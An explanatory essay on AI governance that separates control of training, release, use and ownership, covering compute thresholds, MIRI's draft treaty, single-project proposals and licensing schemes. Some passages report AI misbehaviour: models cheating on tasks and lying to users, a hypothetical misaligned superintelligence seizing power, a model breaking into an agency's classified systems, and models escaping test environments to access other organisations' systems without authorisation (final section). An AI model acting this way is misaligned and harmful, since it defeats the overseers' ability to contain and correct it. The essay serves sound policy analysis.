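# Control of AI development and control of AI use: how they differ and why they are confused

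## What can be controlled: training, release, access, use and ownership

A large AI model passes through several stages before anybody outside the company that built it can use it, and at each stage somebody can stop it. Rules about who may train a model are separate from rules about who may use the finished model and for what, and both are separate from who owns the model or the company behind it. "Control" here means authority over people and organisations, not techniques for restraining a model.

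### One model from chips to users

Suppose a company wants to build a language model, a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. The model will have 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and will learn from 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which developers cut text. The company first needs chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Many AI companies rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. If this company does too, its provider is the first party able to stop the model, by refusing to rent out the chips. A government can also act through the provider. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, suggested that providers should check the identity of their very largest customers and have them declare what they plan to use the computing power for.

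Training then begins, with the model's parameters set to random numbers. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. This goes on for weeks or months. By the end, the numbers, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. The file that contains them is for practical purposes the model, because anyone with a copy can run it and change it. The company can halt pre-training, the data centre can stop hosting it, and a government can forbid it if the law gives it that power. But a law on training has to specify which training runs it covers before there is a model to test, usually by the amount of computation they use.

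One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total over a training run measures the scale of the run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the standard estimate. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

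training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula ignores some work, chiefly the part that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Another way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip can do close to 10^15 operations a second, and training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the maximum. At 40%, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would finish training the imagined model in about eleven days. Training it in three months would still take 2,048 chips, far more than anyone runs at home.

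A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The imagined model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below that threshold but far above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, also places a real model of the same size, Llama-3 70B, just under 10^25 FLOP. Neither is large by 2026 standards. The biggest training run with a known figure in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly eighty times as much as the imagined model.

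Compute appeals to people who want to control development because the company knows both numbers in the formula before it starts training, so a regulator can ask for them in advance. But compute is a crude way to sort models, because better training methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount of it.

Pre-training produces a base model, which the company then refines by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading X-rays or teach it to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone else can use it to undo those refusals. It also needs far less computation than pre-training, so any rule based on counting FLOP can miss it. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, the rule of thumb is that somebody who modifies another company's model becomes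 responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the imagined model, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or another five trillion tokens of training. Hardly any fine-tuner uses close to that much. Whoever decides whether to hand over the weights is best placed to stop a harmful modification.

That decision is the release. The company can also choose not to release the finished model and run it only for its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, sorts the options into seven levels, ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone can download and use as they like. For control, the main divide is between hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the company controls, and customers send requests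 through a website or from their own software. Policy writers call this structured access when the company decides who gets in and what they may do. With open weights, the company publishes the weights for others to download.

A company's management can cancel a release. A regulator can also block one in countries where the law requires a licence or an outside test first. The EU does not require such permission, but from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand fixes, order a company to recall a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

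The stage after release is use, which means running the trained model to get answers. This is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. The imagined model needs about 140 billion operations for each token it produces, which one modern chip can do in a fraction of a second, so an organisation that could never have trained the model can easily run it. A company that hosts the model can close an account, screen requests or withdraw the model from everyone at once. A government can also act through the company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 order by which the US Commerce Department did this.

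A developer cannot switch off a model after openly releasing its weights. Websites that host the file, such as Hugging Face, can take it down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but anyone with a saved copy keeps it. A European recall order could likewise end the company's own distribution but would not reach those copies. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) strongly emphasizes choices about training data and scale, which a developer cannot revise after release.

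Even when access to a model can no longer be controlled, the law can still hold users responsible for what they do with it. A court can convict a fraudster who clones a voice, or hold an employer liable for a hiring program that discriminates, regardless of who trained the model or how they obtained it. Control of use therefore includes rules about purposes as well as rules about access.

### Where a licence could attach

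A government can require licences at more than one point on this path. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. Smith starts this early because a rule that applies only at release does nothing to stop a rival state from stealing the weights from a badly secured data centre during training.

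Smith also describes a scheme that is harder to classify. A government could require a licence only for release, and grant it only to developers who had followed certain rules during training. Nobody would formally need permission to train, but in practice any company that hoped to sell its model would train it the way the regulator wanted. A company that meant to keep its model for itself could ignore the scheme. Calling something a licence therefore explains little unless it is clear what the licence is for, and sometimes it isn't clear. When Conner (2026) examined the American arrangement in October 2026, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, it was still unpublished, and he could not establish, among other things, which models it covered.

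### Who may train, set against who may use

The table below puts permission to train down the side and permission to use across the top. Entries in italics are imagined cases.

| Who may train | Anyone may use | Vetted users may use | Only the developer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | gpt-oss, which OpenAI published as open weights in 2025 | Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta gave to researchers case by case | Google's Flamingo, closed to all outsiders |
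| Licensed firms | *A licensed company's chatbot, open to the public* | *A licensed company's drug-discovery model, open to approved laboratories* | *A model with a licence for training and none yet for release* |
| One body | *A single public project that hosts its model for everybody* | *The same project, open only to approved hospitals and universities* | *A state laboratory that keeps its model to itself* |
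| Nobody | *A ban on new training while people go on using weights already published* | *A ban on new training while older hosted models serve approved customers* | *A ban on new training while a company goes on running an unreleased model* |

"Anyone" in the top row means that no rule prevents training, although cost is still a barrier because a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. This row also shows most clearly that the two permissions can vary separately. OpenAI, Meta and Google all trained without a licence, but their models ended up in three different columns because each company made its own choice about release. The first column shows the converse, since the public could have a chatbot to use under free training, licensed training or a complete ban on new training, although under a ban it would be an old model. Proposals for a treaty that caps training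 belong towards the bottom of the table, and plans for a single international project belong one row up, but the row doesn't determine the column in either case.

The drug-discovery entry adapts an example from *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using such a tool, and someone could use it to find poisons. The public loses little if the tool is restricted to designated users, because patients benefit from the medicines without using the model themselves.

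These forms of control are separate but connected. A model can move from right to left in the table against its developer's wishes. About a week after Meta began giving LLaMA to selected researchers, somebody leaked the weights, and the model has been in the first column ever since. A closed model also doesn't stay exclusive for long if other people are free to build the same thing. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a paper on imitating artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person rebuilt the technique on an open image model in eleven days and released it, so Google's full control over the use of its own code made very little difference.

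The table covers access only. Each of its twelve cells is compatible with strict rules about purposes, or with none.

### Ownership

Ownership means legal title to a model, or to shares in the company that made it, along with the profits and votes. A pension fund that buys a tenth of an AI company gets a claim on dividends and some say in choosing directors, but the purchase doesn't change who is allowed to train or use a model. Even if a government bought the whole company, that would not stop competitors from training whatever they liked. To limit them, the government could forbid all training above some threshold, which doesn't require owning any shares.

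The difference between owning a model and controlling it is most visible with open weights. Meta keeps legal rights over its Llama models through licence terms, but people all over the world have the files and can use them in ways the terms forbid.

Votes matter indirectly, because shareholders who can replace the directors can influence whether the company releases its next model, and to whom. But this influence covers only one company, whereas a licensing law binds every company in the country. Profits can also be distributed without any transfer of shares. A state can tax AI profits and pay them out. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues describe, firms would bind themselves in advance to donate a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Either measure might make many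 people richer, but neither would change the rules on training and use.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies as different as Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI have said that they want to democratise AI. Seger and colleagues found four separate aims behind the phrase:

- Democratising use means making AI tools cheap and simple enough for most people.
- Democratising development means helping more people to build AI. Their example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers made together over a year.
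- Democratising profits means spreading the money, by taxes or by something like the Windfall Clause.
- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects a say in decisions about the other three, for instance through legislation or citizens' assemblies.

The first two aims correspond roughly to the two sides of the table, and the third to the financial side of ownership. Publishing a model's weights is the one decision that doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it lets anyone run the model, which widens use, and fine-tune it, which widens development. This overlap makes it easy to talk about use and development as if they were the same thing.

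More access always serves the first two aims, but governance is different because a public that gets to decide may well choose less access, as voters do with firearms and prescription drugs. If people want certain models kept from general use, carrying out their wish sets back the democratisation of development, which depends on access to models. Seger and colleagues think governance should take priority in such a conflict, on the ground that wide access is only worth having if the people it affects want it. They would prefer companies that mean only "available to everyone" to say so.

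Seger's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* describes how Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended this as an alternative to leaving a powerful technology with "a centralized, unelected entity". Yet one unelected company had decided to give everyone a tool that can also produce damaging fake pictures of real people. Mostaque had a point, because publishing the weights took away the company's power over what users did next. But it also took that power away from everyone else, including any public that might later have voted to restrict access.

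## Proposals to centralise development: a ceiling on training, or a single project

Two plans for centralising AI development are often confused. Under a ceiling on training, nobody, including governments, may train a model above a certain size. Under a single project, one organisation trains the largest models and everyone else must stay below a limit. Both plans need a ban on private training of the largest models and powerful states to enforce it, which helps explain the confusion, but their purposes are nearly opposite. Supporters of a ceiling want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, at least for now, while the international project described below would eventually build it.

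### The call for a prohibition

The shortest proposal for a ceiling is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the American nonprofit published in late 2025. In one sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only if scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if the plan also had "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The signatories do not oppose AI as such. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute wrote that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

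Under the second condition, nobody could build a superintelligence until the public wanted it, even if every researcher agreed that it would be safe. This is close to what Seger and colleagues call democratising governance.

The one-sentence statement leaves open who would certify that scientists agree, how anyone would measure buy-in, and when ordinary AI research becomes development of superintelligence. A treaty would have to answer the last question first, because a ban that takes effect only after someone has built a superintelligence comes too late.

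### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and has since revised it. The treaty would limit training according to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used.

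A developer could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would have to report the run before starting, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and use only methods from an approved list. According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the agreement's technical staff could halt it midway if the results alarmed them. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical staff could authorise some specialised runs, for example for medicine.

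The ceiling is low by current standards. Training the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the limit. To comply, its developer would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Grok 4 took about five hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

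MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits FLOP rather than what a model can do because a FLOP limit is harder to cross by accident. With a limit on capabilities, a developer can cross the line unintentionally and find out only when the model exists.

Existing models would fall under a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these, so they would limit how far anyone can improve them by banning further training above 10^23 FLOP. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this is about 240 billion tokens (10^23 ÷ 6 ÷ 70 billion). A hospital that taught the model its own terminology would stay far below the limit, but a company trying to make an old model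 much stronger might well exceed it. The European rule of thumb for modified models allows about twenty times as much training for the same model, and exceeding that threshold only brings legal duties.

An Executive Council would control the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections and proposes new thresholds. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This differs markedly from an earlier draft, *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that draft, a central international agency reviewed training runs, and a run could go ahead if the agency did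 not respond within thirty days.

The draft would centralise the power to set limits in two governments while giving neither a right to train above the ceiling. Either government could veto raising the ceiling, but it could also veto lowering it, and there would be good reasons to lower it over time.

### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed ceiling on training computation would allow more capable models each year, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a standard estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

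How long a ceiling would last depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger than the ceiling. If efficiency triples every year, a legal run would match it in a little under six years. But the true rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models from 2023 to 2025, puts the yearly gain between 16 and 60 times. At 16 times a year, the gap closes in a little over two years, and at 60 times in about eighteen months. The paper's figures are rough because they come from fitting a line through the most efficient models of each period, and the trend may not hold for larger models. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the ceiling would not remain effective for the decades its supporters want.

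For this reason the draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, into training spread over many small sites, and into the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would sort the restricted work into a controlled class, which researchers could pursue under supervision, and a banned class. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned research. The draft would allow and even encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

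Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. They expect it to affect few people, since perhaps thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the work. They also point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Training methods are also harder to restrict than bomb designs, because a technique that lets a medical company train a diagnostic model with half the data would probably work on a chatbot too. The list of approved methods deals with this bluntly, by keeping any new method out of larger training runs until officials allow it.

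### What users would keep

The announcement of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the agreement as "preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications". Companies could keep running their existing chatbots, and customers could keep using them. Data centres could stay privately owned, and the draft doesn't require governments to own any chips, so a ceiling on training would leave ownership largely as it is.

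But the draft would still place some restrictions on use. Anyone with more than sixteen H100 chips would have to keep them where inspectors could check that they were running approved work and not training a new model. Countries that refused to join would face much tighter restrictions, because the draft lets only members own or operate significant numbers of AI chips. MIRI presents this as an incentive to join, and it would probably be a strong one. It also means that a rule about who may train models would determine which countries may run large models at all.

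The larger loss for ordinary users would come slowly. They could keep using the models that existed when the treaty took effect, plus any small and specialised models developers could build under the limits. They would not get better general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

### Why rules on users would not be enough

Most rules on use are aimed at a person who means harm and a model that does what the person asks. The company can remove that danger by closing the person's account or blocking the request. A misaligned model, however, pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it may do so whoever is using it.

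Scher and colleagues think current methods are likely to produce such models. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can read them well enough to say how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have already found models cheating on tasks and lying to users despite efforts to prevent it. Those faults are tolerable while people can still switch the model off or correct it. A system that had the same faults but was far more capable than humans might take power permanently, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

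If they are right, the user's honesty makes no difference. Closing the model to outsiders wouldn't help much either, since a developer runs the model on its own computers for testing long before any customer sees it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) similarly argues that a superintelligence would act on its own decisions, unlike a nuclear weapon, which a person decides whether to use. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, therefore thinks the US government's 2026 measures (voluntary reviews before release and export controls on finished models) fall far short of what is needed.

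Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for acting on training, which is that inspectors can tell fairly easily whether somebody is creating a new model but would struggle to establish that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous among millions of ordinary tasks. A treaty can leave use mostly alone only if it stops development before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments must control inference too, and those controls would be more invasive.

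It may already be too late for a ceiling on training to be enough by itself. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence simply by running. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Cyberattacks are a different danger from building a superintelligence, but a model can do serious harm with them without any further training. A ceiling adopted now would leave such models in place, so it would also need rules on who may use them and for what purposes.

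The argument from misalignment also supports measures weaker than a ban. It shows that control has to come before use, and a licence to train or a compulsory test before release would meet that condition too. MIRI answers that a licence is only as reliable as the test it depends on, and that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values or how to confirm that it does. Anyone who expects tests to become good enough in time has much less reason to accept a ceiling.

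### The price of a ceiling

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI for as long as the halt lasted. The United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose commercial or military secrets. The plan also requires powers to gather chips into a few places, monitor training and keep track of researchers, which they concede a government could abuse.

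Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse of power. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, control over the most powerful technology in existence might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Their reply is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is very far off, people would live under the surveillance for decades without getting much protection in return. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and they point out that no other industry is allowed to run a risk nearly that large.

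They don't expect governments to sign soon. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal binding only the United States and China might last a couple of years. Their plan therefore starts with small steps, such as governments notifying each other of major training runs.

Miotti admits that a treaty is "a tall order" but finds encouragement in nuclear non-proliferation, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. He also sees broad political support. Those calling for a prohibition in 2025 included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because, as a footnote in the MIRI draft points out, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the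 non-proliferation treaty. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence. The draft would therefore let member states use even cyberattacks or military strikes against a facility that was building superintelligence, once other means had failed.

Scher and colleagues suggest these conditions for ending the halt: a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, strong controls against misuse, and an AI project that proceeds cautiously under global monitoring. A single project could therefore follow a ceiling on training, though other people want one much sooner.

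### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how merging the West's leading AGI projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power and the security of model weights. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

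Supporters of merging Western AI projects usually argue first that it would reduce racing. Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would have no Western rival to beat. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would help less than it seems, because regulation could also slow the companies down. They add that competition can improve safety, since firms look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

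If the United States pooled its chips, it might extend its lead over China, which would leave more time to pause when the most dangerous systems arrived. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop halfway. Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether centralising would make the race between the two countries better or worse.

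Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Today a company that misbehaves has competitors with the expertise to notice and a motive to speak up. It also has to sell good models to the public, or a competitor will. A single project would face neither pressure. It could keep its best systems for itself, and it would probably work closely with the White House, since a president can give one project far more attention than five. At worst, they fear a coup. Someone inside might train the models to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would be able to find out.

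A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack sooner and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller companies combined. The government could instead require every company to have strong security, or provide it. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, but they don't know whether that would outweigh the stronger motive to steal.

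They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and say that no one should be very confident that it would be good. They don't quantify the effects they compare, so the conclusion depends on how heavily one weighs each danger. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who thought it much higher might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for time to work on safety.

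Some people support a merger because they expect one anyway and would rather shape it early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early planning would help if a merger were certain, but they doubt that it is. Rising costs will force out some developers but may leave more than one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and selling it brought in $250 billion, two projects that split the revenue would get $125 billion each, and both would cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and governments can involve themselves through defence contracts without merging projects.

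### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favourable to a single project, provided that several countries run it. It bases the project on Intelsat, through which governments built a shared satellite network from the 1960s on, and sets out who would train the models, who would hold the weights and who would get access.

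The project would contract one or more private companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the training, and would pay for runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise manage. Nobody else in the member countries could train above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval and oversight to check that the new model could not automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's ceiling and about twice the size of the Grok 4 run. Under this plan, companies could legally train many models that MIRI would forbid, while the project itself went on to build superintelligence.

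The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and it would take six of them to unlock a model. A technique called Shamir's secret sharing makes this possible. The key that decrypts the weights becomes one point on a polynomial curve of degree five, and each country receives a different point on it. Any six points determine the curve, so six countries can work out the key. Five countries learn nothing about the key, because every possible key still fits the points they have.

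This would prevent the United States from taking the stored files. But a model has to be unlocked before it can answer anyone, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. The plan therefore gives the leaders of all the founding countries a switch that can shut down the data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note with fuller footnotes, concedes that the United States might refuse this, and suggests that each country could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

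Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52%, the other founders 15% between them and countries in good standing 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale to other investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block either decision, since everyone else together would have only 48%.

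The United States might also be able to push one through, depending on whether the total includes non-voting shares. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or almost 68%, just over the two-thirds threshold. The main constraint would then be the need to win over five other founders.

A country outside the project could buy cheap but restricted access to hosted models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits if it had verifiably not trained above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member. Countries that failed either condition would get none of this, and members would exclude them from all AI-related trade. The project would own the models and its shares would carry votes, so ownership would bring a degree of control that it doesn't bring under a ceiling.

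The plan would require the United States to accept limits on its own power, and the proposed incentives are mostly material. Partners would share the costs and could promise it priority access to scarce chips. They might also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. All of this is speculative, and the note is presented as work in progress. Its author still leaned towards an international project when writing it but has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment than they once did.

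### One trainer, many sellers

Under the Intelsat plan, a two-thirds vote decides how widely people may use each model. A single project could instead be designed for wide use. Hadshar and Davidson describe a version that would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would then have to share models close to its best with many private companies. Those companies would fine-tune the models and compete to sell access. Customers would choose among dozens of products, much as they do now, but all of the products would come from the same few training runs.

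At the other extreme, the same project could train the same models and reserve them for ministries and the armed forces. Its monopoly on training would be equally complete in both cases. The cases differ in what happens to a model after testing, which depends on a few choices.

The effect of licensing depends partly on how far the licensed models may lag behind the best. If the project could keep a model for itself for three years before sharing it, the gap between the project and everyone else could be enormous even if plenty of products were on sale. As a safeguard, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring any leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. A project with a 10^27 FLOP model would have to sell the weights of a 10^26 FLOP model, assuming equally good training methods. This would keep others within reach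 of the leader, but it would also spread powerful weights more widely.

The form of access matters for the same reason. If companies fine-tune a model on the project's computers, the project can see what they do and cut them off. That makes misuse easier to stop, but it also lets the project punish a company that criticises it. If companies receive the weights, they no longer depend on the project's goodwill, but the project can no longer detect misuse this way or stop it by cutting off access.

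Funding would also have some influence on access. A project that depends on sales has a reason to find customers that a tax-funded project lacks. The Intelsat plan pays its investors a share of the profits, which would give them a motive to vote for wider access, at least where it was profitable.

The licensing rules would then have to stay in force. Today a company sells its models because it would lose business to competitors if it stopped, whereas a single project would sell them because a rule required it to. Hadshar and Davidson warn that the people in charge could reverse the rule once they had enough power to ignore objections. Even if they never reversed it, every company and user would depend on their decision to keep it. Courts or a legislature outside the project, or equal terms for all licensees, could make a reversal harder, but Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a design they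 thought nearly robust enough.

They also mention a way to avoid creating a single trainer. Several companies could keep building models, but each would need a central body's approval before training one significantly more capable than existing models.

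## Proposals to oversee the companies that build the largest models

A middle position between a ceiling on training and a single project is to let several companies keep training large models under public supervision. The supervision can be as light as a duty to publish a safety plan or as heavy as a licence for every large training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed case for such supervision.

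### The 2023 case

The paper had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who did not necessarily agree with every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" means the definition includes models that nobody has tested yet. It leaves out narrow tools, even deadly ones, such as a drug-discovery system that researchers had recently set to look for poisons and that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better.

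They gave three reasons for regulating frontier models:

- A model can turn out to have a dangerous ability that its developer neither planned nor noticed.
- Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably stop people from doing harm with it.
- Models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards.

Tests for hidden abilities have to start before release, and monitoring for harm by users is needed afterwards. Developers also have to protect the weights as soon as they exist. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules to cover development, release and the period after it.

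"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to make companies comply. This could be a supervisory body with the power to punish them, or a licence for "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". The word "potentially" suggests less certainty about requiring a licence to train models. The paper raised concerns about regulating too heavily as well as too slowly. In the United States, a licence for publishing weights would also face free-speech objections.

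"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) called self-regulation by companies an important first step but not enough on its own. It also acknowledged that its definition of frontier models was too imprecise for a statute. As a starting point, it suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation, and most later proposals have done the same.

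### What a licence can cover

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains a much firmer plan. The campaign group would turn national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, into regulators with three kinds of licence to issue:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present a plan for reducing the risks, including how they would shut the system down.
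- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to keep track of their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence, for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

The imagined 70-billion-parameter model would not need a training licence, because its training run uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the threshold. But its data centre would need a compute licence. Training the model in three months takes 2,048 H100 chips, which together can perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, twenty times the limit. The regulator could therefore find out about the run from the data centre, even though the developer did not need permission for it.

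About a hundred H100s would be enough to reach the limit for a compute licence. If they achieved 40% of their top speed, they would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

A limit this low makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among small sites. It would also cover universities and ordinary companies that do not intend to train a frontier model.

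People who only use a chatbot would need no licence. The application licence comes closest to a rule about use, but it is mainly a check on whether someone has made an approved model stronger.

ControlAI's plan would also prohibit some systems whatever their size, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape the environment their developers put them in, or improve other AI systems. A regulator could take away the licences of a company that broke these prohibitions, delete its systems and seek criminal charges. The plan therefore combines licensing with a ban, because companies could compete under licence but could not build a superintelligence.

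A regulator deciding on a training licence has no finished model to test. To address this, *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval twice, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for new types of aircraft. The requirement would apply to any model above some large compute threshold.

Before training, the company would give the regulator details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities would develop, and evidence of the company's safety and security measures. During training, which would be monitored, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its release and the safety measures the company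 had to keep up afterwards.

Approval to train a model and approval to release it each cover a gap that the other leaves. If a company needed permission only for release, it could use an untested model internally, and a thief could take the weights before the regulator had any say. If it needed permission only for training, the regulator would have to rely on forecasts, which can be badly wrong when abilities appear unexpectedly, and nobody would have to check the finished model before its public release.

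Events in 2026 support the case for overseeing models before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

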